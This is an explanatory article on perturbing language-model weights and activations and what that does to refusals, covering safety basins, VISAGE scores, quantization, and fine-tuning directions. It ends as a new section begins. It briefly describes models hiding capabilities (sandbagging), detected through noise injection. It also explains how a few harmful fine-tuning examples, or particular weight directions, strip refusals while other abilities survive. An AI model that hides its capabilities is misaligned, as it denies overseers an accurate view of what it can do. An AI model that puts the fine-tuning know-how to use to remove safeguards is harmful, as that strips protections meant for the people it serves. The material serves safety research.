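# Adding noise to a neural network's weights and activations, and what it does to safety behaviour

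## What it means to add noise to a network

Adding noise to a neural network means randomly changing the numbers inside it, usually after training. Researchers do this to see how the network's behaviour changes, and with language models they often look at whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If noise removes the refusals but leaves the model's prose and arithmetic intact, then safety training has produced something more fragile than the rest of the model. Researchers also add noise to models that hide what they can do (sandbagging), since a random change may disrupt the hiding before it disrupts the ability.

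### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation uses two kinds of numbers. The weights, or parameters, are learned during training and stay the same for every prompt; a mid-sized open model has seven or eight billion of them. The activations are the intermediate values that the model computes from a particular prompt.

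Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position the stream is a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. A layer has two parts. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the stream and overwrites nothing. If h is the stream before the layer, then

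h′ = h + Attention(h), and the stream after the layer is h′ + MLP(h′).

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step that real models apply. The final stream is the encoded input plus everything the layers have added. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has a stream 4,096 numbers wide and 32 layers of two blocks each, so 64 blocks add to the stream before a final matrix turns it into scores for the vocabulary. An error that enters early stays in the sum, and every later layer takes it as input.

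After its first stage of training, on a very large body of text, a model has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further, and the most visible result is that it refuses requests it has learned to treat as harmful. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list the main methods used in this second stage: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's preferences among answers guide the training; constitutional AI, which replaces much of that feedback with an AI's judgements based on written principles; and direct preference optimization, which learns from the preferences without a separate reward model. They describe this stage as making fairly small, targeted changes to the weights.

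Researchers only partly know where refusal is located in a model. They can make a model more or less likely to refuse by moving its residual stream along a single direction, but Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may not account for all of refusal, which may involve several layers and components. Random noise is useful here because it can be applied without a theory of where the behaviour is located.

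### Two places to put the noise

Weights enter the computation mostly as matrices. A matrix W takes an input vector x and produces Wx. **Weight noise** replaces W with

W + E, where every entry of E is an independent draw from N(0, σ²),

the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, did this in its plainest form, adding a separate random number to every parameter of the model.

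**Activation noise** leaves the weights unchanged and replaces an activation vector h with h + e as the model runs, where e is again random. The experimenter has to choose where in the model to do this. Liu and colleagues added noise to the model's hidden states. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) studied models that pass their activations through the same block of layers several times. They added noise only to the state at the start of the loop, at the last position of the prompt.

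Weight noise and activation noise can be indistinguishable in the output of one matrix on one input. The disturbed matrix produces Wx + Ex. Each entry of Ex is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers weighted by the entries of x, so it is also Gaussian, with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The two kinds of noise differ across many inputs because weight noise applies the same E to every token of every prompt, so inputs that point in similar directions receive similar errors. The result is a slightly different model that is consistent with itself. If the experimenter redraws activation noise on each run, the model keeps its original weights but its computation varies between runs, even on the same prompt.

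Weight noise and activation noise both differ from the randomness that users already see in chatbots, which comes from sampling the next token from the computed probabilities. They also differ from quantization, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization's rounding errors can be similar in size to added noise, but they are determined by the values being rounded rather than drawn at random.

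### Older uses of weight noise

Noise in the weights began as a training aid. In 1992 Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, analysed what happens when noise disturbs the weights of a small network while it learns. They expanded the training objective to expose the penalty terms that the noise introduces. For additive noise and a loss L, the modern version of that calculation is short:

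average of L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each weight).

The second term measures curvature, so training under noise favours solutions around which the loss is flat, meaning that a small change in any weight barely raises it. Murray and Edwards predicted better generalisation to new data and better tolerance of faults, and simulations on two classification problems supported both predictions. Jim, Horne and Giles (1994) describe related work from the same period. Hanson's 1990 learning rule gave each weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value, and Bishop proved that training on noisy data amounts to a standard form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting.

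The other motive for adding noise came from hardware. Murray and Edwards had in mind "inaccurate" analog devices, which cannot hold a weight exactly. A network for such a device has to work even when its weights are slightly wrong. To test whether it can, researchers add small errors to the weights and measure how much worse it performs. *A Quantitative Study of Fault Tolerance, Noise Immunity, and Generalization Ability* (2000) worked out such measurements for disturbances of both weights and inputs. Reinforcement learning researchers later made random changes to the weights of an agent's policy to help it explore different courses of action. The language-model experiments are closest to the hardware tests, because they add noise after training to find out what breaks.

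### Fresh noise, one random direction, a chosen direction

A model's weights can be pictured as one point in a space with an axis for each weight. Any disturbance to the weights moves that point some distance in some direction, and experiments differ in how they pick the direction.

Tice and colleagues raised σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drew new noise E at every step, and repeated the whole sweep with five random seeds. Neighbouring points on their curves are therefore independently perturbed models at similar distances from the original.

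Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, picked one random direction and moved the model's weights along it, measuring the model at 20 steps. They write the changed weights as θ + αd, where θ is the original weights, d is the fixed direction, and α is the distance, which is negative for moves in the opposite direction. The paper introduced the "safety basin", a region around the original weights in which random changes barely affect refusals. Because every point on a curve uses the same direction, an unlucky draw would distort the whole curve, whereas with fresh noise at each point it would distort only one. To check for this, Peng and colleagues sampled eight directions on one model and found that the average over three was close to the average over all eight.

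The third option is to choose the direction for its effect. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, define the worst-case direction as the δ that maximises the loss L(θ + αδ), subject to δ having the same length as typical Gaussian noise. The equal length makes the comparison with random directions fair. A chosen direction need not be the worst one. They also took the direction in which fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) had moved a model, and rescaled it to the same length.

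Two random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular. Peng and colleagues give the typical cosine between them as √(2/(πn)) for n weights, which is about 0.00001 for seven billion weights. A random direction is also almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, including the one along which safety training moved the weights. Random noise therefore undoes hardly any of the safety training, even when the noise is larger than the small change that training made to the weights. Noise of standard deviation σ has total length σ√n, but only about σ of that lies along any one direction. If random noise harms refusals, it does so by disrupting the computations that refusals depend on, and the same noise affects everything else the model does.

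### Stating how large the noise is

Papers state the strength of noise in three main ways, and the numbers look deceptively alike.

The first scale is absolute, with σ in the same units as the weights. Tice and colleagues used this scale and stopped at 0.01 because output became incoherent beyond it. An absolute σ is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the weights, because a σ of 0.002 changes small weights proportionally far more than large ones.

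The second is a fraction of a layer's weight norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Peng and colleagues rescaled their random direction layer by layer so that its length in each layer equalled that layer's norm. Their α is then a proportion, and α = 0.1 is a step one tenth as long as the layer's own weights. To convert, take a layer with n weights whose root-mean-square size (a typical magnitude, ignoring sign) is w. Its norm is w√n, the noise has length close to σ√n, and so

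α ≈ σ√n / (w√n) = σ / w.

The number of weights cancels. Relative noise is simply σ divided by the typical weight.

Researchers usually measure activation noise on a third scale, as a fraction of the standard deviation of the activations it disturbs, as Liu and colleagues did. Olszowiec and colleagues scaled their noise to the length of the whole state vector, so an amplitude of 4 means noise four times as long as the state. The two conventions nearly coincide when activations average near zero, but even then the ratios are comparable only if the noise enters at the same places.

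For example, a square matrix in a model of width 4,096 has 4,096² entries, about 16.8 million. If its root-mean-square weight is 0.02, its norm is 0.02 × 4,096 ≈ 82. Noise with σ = 0.002 has length 0.002 × 4,096 ≈ 8.2, so the relative noise is 10%. These values are illustrative; real weights vary in size between models and layers.

A generic input x, one with no special relation to the weights, whose 4,096 entries have a typical size of 1, has a length of √4,096 = 64. Each entry of the undisturbed output Wx is a sum of 4,096 products of mixed sign, which largely cancel, leaving a typical size of 0.02 × 64 = 1.28. By the same reasoning, each entry of Ex has a typical size of 0.002 × 64 = 0.128. The noise therefore changes the output by 10%, the same proportion by which it changes the weights.

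Trained matrices, however, respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. Gaussian noise affects all directions equally, so the relative error is less than 10% for inputs that get a strong response and more than 10% for those that get a weak one. Errors also accumulate across the model. A signal that passes through two such matrices in a row has an error of about 14%, because the squares of the errors add, and later layers work from an input that is already wrong. The combined effect over 32 layers has to be measured.

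In this example, a change of the same length, 8.2, causes a much larger error if it is lined up exactly with the input x instead of being spread at random over the 16.8 million entries. The error in the output then has length 8.2 × 64, which is 64 times the error from random noise and more than six times the length of the output itself.

Tice and colleagues stopped at a σ of 0.01, which would be relative noise of 50% on these illustrative weights. Peng and colleagues similarly found that models broke completely when perturbed by more than about half their norm. The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on the assumed weight scale of 0.02.

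The σ values in two papers need careful reading. In some of their experiments, Tice and colleagues applied the noise through low-rank adapters, pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to each weight matrix. They set the adapter σ to r^(1/4) × √(direct σ), where r is the rank, equal to 8, so a direct σ of 0.002 becomes an adapter σ of about 0.075. This conversion matches the average size of the noise but not its shape, because a rank-8 product acts in only eight directions, while direct noise is spread over thousands. Liu and colleagues describe their weight noise as absolute and give σ values of 1 to 2. At σ = 1, their version of Llama-3-8B still predicted text almost as well as before. If the weights are anywhere near 0.02, noise with a literal standard deviation of 1 would be about fifty times their size, so these values must be in some other unit and are not comparable with the 0.01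 of Tice and colleagues.

### What the experiments measure, and what gibberish scores

Every experiment needs a measure of safety and a measure of general ability. The usual safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a scoring method counts as answered. The requests come from public collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench. There are two types of scoring method.

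Refusal-phrase matching takes the least compute. A program searches the answer for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a successful attack. The program can mistake other text for a refusal. Peng and colleagues noticed that an untuned Llama 2 model, which had no safety training, sometimes repeated the safety instructions that preceded the user's request, and the matcher counted the repetition as a refusal. The opposite error matters more under noise, because a model too damaged to form a sentence produces no refusal phrase, so the matcher counts its output as a successful attack.

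In classifier-scored ASR, a second language model labels the answer as harmful or not. Liu and colleagues used two such classifiers, HarmBench's and Llama Guard 3, as well as phrase matching.

Benchmark accuracy and perplexity are the common measures of general ability. Accuracy is the share of test questions the model gets right, and its floor depends on the test. Guessing earns about 25% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, so a score of 25% shows no remaining ability. On free-form arithmetic problems, gibberish earns zero. Right-or-wrong scoring also hides gradual decline, because the score moves only when an answer changes between right and wrong. Chen and colleagues found that scoring generated answers this way gives flat regions with steep edges, while scores based on the probability of the correct answer change smoothly. They don't think the flatness is only an artefact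 of scoring, because models inside the flat region often reword their answers and still get them right.

Perplexity involves no judging of answers. The experimenter feeds the model a fixed human text of N tokens and records the probability p that it gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p).

A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Higher is worse, and a model that writes gibberish normally scores very high. Perplexity does not measure refusals, because the test text contains no requests.

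These measures can differ widely. For example, Liu and colleagues quantized both the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 4 bits, which severely degraded the model.

| Measure | Original model | Wrecked model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.6 | 3,232 |
| Mean accuracy on 11 tasks | 68% | 31% |
| ASR, HarmBench classifier | 30% | 0% |
| ASR, Llama Guard 3 | 31% | 72% |
| ASR, refusal phrases | 33% | 100% |

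The three safety scores agree to within four points on the intact model, but range from 0% to 100% on the model wrecked by quantization. Phrase matching found no refusals and counted every attack as a success, while the HarmBench classifier found no harmful help and counted every attack as a failure. A reader who saw only one of these two scores could conclude that quantization had made the model perfectly unsafe or perfectly safe. Llama Guard's 72% is harder to explain, but the wrecked model's output is probably unlike anything Llama Guard was trained to judge.

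Phrase matching can also misclassify fluent answers. At one noise level, Olszowiec and colleagues examined 73 answers in which a small model no longer refused a request that it had refused without noise. Phrase matching counts all 73 as successful attacks, but the model went along with the harmful request in only 12. In 24 it misread the request, typically by one word, and answered a harmless version, and in 25 it began a chain of reasoning that never reached an answer.

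The simplest safeguard is to ask the same perturbed model a harmless question. Peng and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 at five points along a random direction. At both α = 0.5 and α = −0.5, the model answered an arithmetic problem about a start-up's software budget with disconnected fragments, and its reply to a request for help with computer viruses was no more coherent.

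## How far weights can move at random before refusals fail

The model broke down at both ends of this random direction but still worked at three points in between. At α = 0, the original Llama 2 solved the arithmetic problem and refused the request about viruses. At α = −0.25, the model still solved the problem in fluent prose but began to answer the harmful request. At α = 0.25, it refused the harmful request but failed the arithmetic problem, objecting that the question did not give the total, which was what the question asked for. On these two prompts, a random step a quarter as long as the weights could break either the refusal or the arithmetic while leaving the other intact.

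### The safety basin in four open models

Peng and colleagues were the first to map refusals across weight space in this way. They tested the 7B chat version of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B v0.2 and Vicuna 7B v1.5, a chat model built on Llama 2's pretrained weights. At each step along a direction, the changed model answered the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, without random sampling. They scored the answers by phrase matching, which had agreed closely with GPT-4's judgments in an earlier study they cite. With 80 requests, each answer changes the attack success rate (ASR) by 1.25 percentage points.

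In all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed about the same near the original weights. Farther out, it rose to nearly 100% over so short a distance that the curve resembles a step function. The stable region around the original weights, called a safety basin, differed in width and depth between models. Its existence was surprising because a few steps of fine-tuning can destroy a model's refusals, which had suggested that small random changes to the weights would do the same.

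Phrase matching counts gibberish as a successful attack, so it can't distinguish a model that complies from one that no longer writes coherently. Three checks suggest that the basin's steep edge isn't just the point where the model becomes incoherent. The basin kept its shape when Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, scored the responses, and again on a second set of requests covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. Llama 2's perplexity along one random direction, measured on the 80 prompts of MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat tasks, also stayed low until |α| passed 0.4. Between the edge of the basin and 0.4, then, the model writes fluently but no longer refuses. However, fluency is a weak test of ability, as the failed arithmetic at α = 0.25 shows, and only Llama 2 was tested for it.

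### Scoring the basin

To compare models, Peng and colleagues reduced each curve to a single number called VISAGE. If S(α) is the ASR at distance α and S_max is its highest possible value, 100, then

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, using only the points where S(α) < S_max.

They average the result over three random directions. A higher score means a safer neighbourhood.

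For example, if five points had ASRs of 0, 0, 10, 60 and 100, the last would be excluded because it has reached the maximum. The other four would have margins of 100, 100, 90 and 40, which average 82.5.

The exclusion keeps thoroughly broken models out of the average, but it also means that one extra refusal can sharply lower the score and make a model look much less safe. If the model at the fifth point refused one request out of 80, its ASR would be 98.75, so the point would count with a margin of 1.25 and the score would fall from 82.5 to about 66. The exclusion also removes most of the information about width. A model with an ASR of 0 at the centre and 100 everywhere else would score a perfect 100.

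Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave width to future work, but the "V" stands for "volumetric", and *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats the score as a measure of the basin's volume. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the score to rank defences and reports 56.1 for its own method of repairing a fine-tuned model, the highest among the methods it compares. A higher score may reflect a deeper basin, a wider one or both.

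With its default instructions, Llama 2 scored 85.32 and Mistral v0.2 scored 82.04. Llama 3, which had no default instructions and borrowed Llama 2's, scored 90.40. Vicuna v1.5 appears twice in the paper, at 73.26 and 77.37, with no explanation of the difference. If different random draws caused it, gaps of three or four points between models mean little, including the one between Llama 2 and Mistral. On the unperturbed models, the ASR over all 520 AdvBench requests ranged only from 0.19% for Llama 2 to 2.5% for Vicuna, so an ordinary refusal test barely separates them.

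### Fine-tuning as a way out of the basin

Peng and colleagues proposed VISAGE to predict how well a model's refusals would survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 and Vicuna for five epochs (passes through the data) on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then measured the ASR on all 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
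| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The model with the higher VISAGE score stayed safer, by 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points. But with only two models, a score with no predictive value would rank them correctly half the time. Ten examples were also enough to ruin the safety of both models.

They next plotted the model's position after each epoch of fine-tuning along the straight line from the original weights to the final ones. A random direction would show little of this movement because it is nearly perpendicular to the path that training takes. Llama 2 moved farther from its starting point with each epoch until it left the region of low ASR. When they added 100 safe examples to the 100 harmful ones, the model stayed inside that region, and the final ASR was 0.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Vicuna.

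Peng and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning breaks safety by moving the model out of its basin, but this explains less than it seems to, because any line from a safe model to an unsafe one has to leave the safe region somewhere. The region on this plot also isn't the one that random directions revealed, since it lies along a path that training selected. The plot does show that the safe and unsafe models lie in different places, and that safe examples change where training ends up.

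The basin also depends on the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. Changing the prompt changed the VISAGE scores, in one case enormously.

| Model | Its own prompt | No prompt | Llama 2's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.32 | 80.68 | 85.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | (none) | 81.10 | 90.40 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 74.11 | 20.78 | 85.66 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.04 | 64.90 | 73.69 |
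| Vicuna 7B v1.3 | 82.03 | 56.13 | 80.18 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.37 | 73.56 | 81.62 |

Removing the prompt lowered the score of every model that had one. Mistral v0.2 and Vicuna v1.3 both scored lower with Llama 2's prompt, which spells out safety rules, than with their own prompts. This contradicts Peng and colleagues' claim that Llama 2's prompt improves safety on all the models. A prompt that told the model to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" lowered Mistral v0.1's score by more than 21 points and slightly raised Llama 2's.

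Without a system prompt, one Vicuna model refused less often with its original weights than after small random changes to them. Noise can also protect a model from some jailbreak prompts, which fail on slightly perturbed copies of the model they were written for.

### Basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge

Peng and colleagues believed that only safety had a basin. They wrote that general ability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually as the weights move away. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on newer models and found basins for almost everything they tested. They moved Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8B Mistral model along random directions, and measured safety on AdvBench, general knowledge on MMLU, mathematics on the word problems of GSM8K, and coding on HumanEval. They did not rescale the direction layer by layer, so their α is an absolute noise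 scale, the same quantity as σ.

On Qwen2.5-7B the safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to α = 0.001. Mathematics held at 0.84 and general knowledge at 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. Coding shows the whole course of the decline:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

This curve starts flat, then slopes gently, then becomes steep. "Basin" is a fair name for this shape, although the gentle slope makes the edge less abrupt than the word suggests.

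Chen and colleagues argue that pre-training creates a broad basin for basic ability, and that later training creates narrower ones near it for safety, mathematics and coding. Their width depends on the model and how its developer trained it. The safety basin was as wide as the basic one in Llama and Qwen but much narrower in Mistral, so at some noise levels Mistral still answers general questions correctly but has begun to lose its refusals. Chen and colleagues expect Mistral to lose safety more easily than the other two when fine-tuned on new data. They did not isolate what in Mistral's training made its safety basin narrower.

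Results were similar in three models that process both images and text. Their ability to read text in images survived the most noise, while their ability to reason about charts and refuse hateful requests survived less. This fits the idea that the abilities a model acquires last are the easiest to disturb. But the reasoning tasks are also harder, and Chen and colleagues found that harder text tasks had narrower basins, so difficulty may account for some of the pattern.

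They also say that scores inside a basin are "literally unchanged". Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, give reason to doubt it. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, drawing 1,000 perturbations per model, and tested the results on three sets of mathematical problems, including GSM8K. Many perturbed models scored worse than the original and many scored better. They define solution density as

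δ(m) = the probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m,

where s is the test score and ε the noise. It is the chance that a random change improves the score by at least m, and it rose steadily with model size. The improvements were mostly specialised, so that a perturbation that helped with one task tended to hurt others. Some of the gains came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning.

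Chen and colleagues reported an unchanged GSM8K score for Qwen2.5-7B at the same noise scale. However, their table rounds to two decimals, which could hide small changes, and it covers only one direction, which gives little evidence about the best and worst of a thousand. It seems safer to describe the score as nearly flat on average.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring produces a flat floor

Chen and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Peng and colleagues mainly to the choice between right-or-wrong and probability-based scores. A small invented example shows how the same model can produce a basin under one kind of score and a smooth slope under the other.

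Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token. At the start of its answer to a harmful request, it gives 95% probability to a word that begins a refusal and 3% to a word that begins a helpful reply, so the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 3.5. Suppose also that the weights move in steps, each of which reduces that logarithm by 0.5. The refusal word's probability falls at every step, to about 86% after three and about 60% after six, but the model still refuses, so a safety score that records only whether it refuses stays at 1. On the seventh step the helpful word becomes more probable, 50% to 48%, and the score drops to 0.

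How sharp the edge is for a whole set of requests depends on how much these starting leads vary. If all 80 requests have similar leads, the model stops refusing them at about the same distance, and the ASR jumps. If the leads vary widely, the answers flip one by one and the ASR rises gradually. AdvBench consists of blatantly harmful requests that resemble one another, whereas an exam mixes easy and hard questions. This difference could make refusals fail more abruptly than exam scores drop, even without any special geometry in the weights.

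Chen and colleagues found that perturbing weights within the basin also changes the wording of refusals. They asked nine perturbed copies of Qwen2.5-7B for help hacking a government database, again with no randomness in sampling. All nine refused, though their wording varied, and one offered advice on cybersecurity instead.

### Is the basin peculiar to safety?

The evidence for Peng and colleagues' claim is slight, because they tested only three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) on Llama 2 along one random direction. Two of the curves also don't fit the description of a peak at the original weights. Algebra scored highest at α = 0.2, and foreign policy scored slightly higher at α = 0.15 than at the original weights. We would expect off-centre peaks if random changes sometimes improve a score, as Gan and Isola found.

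Scoring may not explain the whole disagreement, because a multiple-choice exam usually marks each answer right or wrong too, even when the examiner picks the model's answer by comparing probabilities. The spacing of the measurements could also matter. Twenty steps between −0.5 and 0.5 put neighbouring points about 0.05 apart. For weights with a typical size of 0.02, as in the earlier illustration, the flat region that Chen and colleagues found for mathematics and general knowledge in Qwen ends at a relative noise of about 0.075. On the coarser grid, a plateau that narrow would contain only the centre and one point on either side, making it hard to tell from a rounded peak.

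Chen and colleagues found capability basins across several models and tasks, so the basin shape is not unique to safety. Refusals may still fail more suddenly than many other abilities. The claim that the shape is unique to safety persists in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, which contrasts a flat, sharp-edged safety landscape with the landscape for capability.

### Larger models and longer training

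Larger models have wider basins. Qwen2.5-0.5B has hardly any, and its scores change smoothly with distance, as they do in small networks. The 7B model has clear basins, and those of the 32B model are nearly twice as wide. Peng and colleagues saw the same trend on a smaller scale, with a wider safety basin in the 13B version of Llama 2 than in the 7B version. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that large networks have many equivalent weight settings close together, and that the training algorithm tends to settle in flat regions.

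It is less clear whether longer training also widens basins. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter model and found that its basin widened during pre-training. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added Gaussian noise of a fixed size to each. The noise raised perplexity more in models trained on more tokens. Longer training also improved the models without noise, so perplexity after noise first fell with more training and then rose.

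The two results may describe different stages of training. Chen and colleagues trained for eight times the usual compute-optimal budget of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or about 160. For the 30-million-parameter model in the second experiment, 4 billion tokens is about 130 per parameter, and 128 billion is more than 4,000. The second experiment therefore begins roughly where the first one ends, so basins could widen at first and shrink later. Neither experiment tested this on refusals.

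### How many random directions are harmless?

To check whether a handful of random directions could represent a space with billions of dimensions, Chen and colleagues counted each direction as a success if the AdvBench score did not change at all. They then used the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact method, to calculate how low the true success rate could be given the number of successes observed. They report with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score unchanged at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.02, this lower bound falls to 65%.

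The bound is simplest when every sample succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The method sets this equal to 0.005, half of the permitted 1% error, and solves for p. For n = 51, p is about 0.90, so 51 harmless directions in a row would support the 90% claim, regardless of how many dimensions the space has. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples, which allows a precise estimate even when some directions fail.

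The noise scales in this result are doubtful. In the paper's own table, the safety score is perfectly flat only up to σ = 0.001, and at 0.006 the model cannot write a working program, so it would be odd if 90% of directions left refusals untouched at 0.01. The paper also gives σ for the same basin as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The correct value is 0.003, because the paper reports the basin's radius, σ√n, as about 251, and 0.003 × √(7 billion) ≈ 251. The statistical test probably contains a factor-of-ten error too. If so, the 90% figure belongs to σ = 0.001 and the 65% figure to σ = 0.002, which would agree with the table.

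Whatever the correct scale is, the bound applies only to random directions, not to directions chosen deliberately or found by training.

### Random, fine-tuning and worst-case directions

Chen and colleagues compared directions of equal length, using repeated gradient steps to find the worst-case one. That direction had no basin. In all three models, every ability had collapsed by the smallest step they plotted.

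Directions from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. The direction towards the developer's own long-context version of the model, which the researchers treat as benign fine-tuning, looked much like a random one. Training for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower and steeper basin. Training for ten steps on harmful requests from AdvBench, paired with compliant answers, gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while performance in mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

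The same paper also covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to write insecure code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The safety basin was much narrower when the weights moved in the direction of insecure-code training than in the direction of secure-code training, but the MMLU basins were about equally wide. A model can therefore lose its safety in the insecure-code direction while keeping its general knowledge.

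The actual distances are even more telling than the rescaled curves. These are the lengths of several changes to the weights of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B:

| Destination | Distance from the original weights |
|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on AdvBench | 0.071 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, lower learning rate | 0.25 |
| After fine-tuning on Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 |
| The base model, before instruction and safety training | 25.98 |
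| The developer's long-context version | 152.06 |
| Radius of the random basin at σ = 0.003 | about 251 |

The table puts the base model, which never had the safety training, at about a tenth of the basin's radius from the original model, a distance at which random noise is mostly harmless. Chen and colleagues take the table as support for the view that fine-tuning inside the basin preserves earlier abilities, but the base model's position means that not every model inside the basin is safe. The basin is better understood as describing typical directions, so distance from the original alone does not show a developer whether a model's refusals have survived.

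Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain mathematically why typical directions do so little. For a small change Δθ, the loss of a trained behaviour is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in each direction. For a random step of length η in a space of n weights, the average loss is η²/(2n) times the trace of F, which is the sum of its sensitivities over all directions. If only a few directions are sensitive, dividing by n makes the average tiny.

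Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, that 1,000 directions are equally sensitive and that the rest have no effect. A step entirely within the sensitive directions does 7 million times as much damage as a random step of the same length. Because damage grows with the square of the step's length, the random step would have to be about 2,600 times longer to do the same damage. The 1,000 is invented, but a gap of that order is realistic. The basin radius of 251 is about 3,500 times the length of the AdvBench fine-tuning.

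By this argument, fine-tuning on harmless data ought to be safe too, since its direction has no obvious connection with refusals. It often is not, and Springer, Lee and colleagues trace the reason to the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If g is the gradient at the start, the weights after a short training time t have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) (∇g) g.

The first term is the initial direction, which may avoid the sensitive directions almost entirely. The second describes how the path bends, which can be towards them. In that case, movement into the sensitive region grows as t², and the damage, which is proportional to the square of that movement, grows as t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16, so on a graph the damage stays low for a long time and the failure appears sudden.

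The proof assumes that the bend points towards the sensitive directions, and measuring that bend in a large model still takes too much computation. The experiments support other parts of the theory. A few directions in F dominated on safe answers to harmful questions. The researchers also measured how much each fine-tuning update to Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B overlapped with those directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was generally higher for datasets that damaged safety, except for a selected subset of Alpaca. The relationship was unclear when they used low-rank adapters.

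Two other papers map how the effect on safety depends on the direction in which the weights move. *LoX* (2025) plots the ASR of a safety-trained Llama 2 7B in a plane that contains its fine-tuning directions. The model sits in a narrow valley, and harmless fine-tuning can push it into an unsafe region. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a "narrow safety basin", also in Llama 2 7B. They define the alignment direction as the difference between the weights of the safety-trained model and those of its counterpart without safety training. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved refusals, but moving them in a harmful fine-tuning direction, nearly perpendicular to it, quickly destroyed refusals.

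Experiments with random noise contradict Yang and colleagues' inference that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction is dangerous in general. A random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, yet the model tolerates a long step along it. The danger must therefore come from particular perpendicular directions. Penalising all perpendicular movement may still work as a precaution, because it also limits movement in the harmful directions.

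A guarantee that covers every direction is possible, but it is very small. Chen and colleagues adapt randomised smoothing, a technique that judges a model by its average score under Gaussian noise. If that average is p before fine-tuning, then after a move of length r in any direction, even the worst, it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below z. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 lowers the guaranteed score to 61%, and a move of 0.01 lowers it to 2%. The shortest fine-tuning in their table moved the weights by 0.071. Training a model to tolerate more noise would raise σ and extend the guarantee in proportion, but at p = 0.9 the basin would have to be nearly 20 times wider before the formula promised even a 50% score for that run.

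## Weight noise, activation noise and rounding error compared on one model

The safety basin experiments disturbed only the weights. Liu and colleagues disturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct with weight noise, activation noise and quantization, and ran the same tests on each disturbed copy. They were looking for weaknesses to repair, but their measurements also show whether the loss of refusals depends on the kind of disturbance or only on how much it damages the model.

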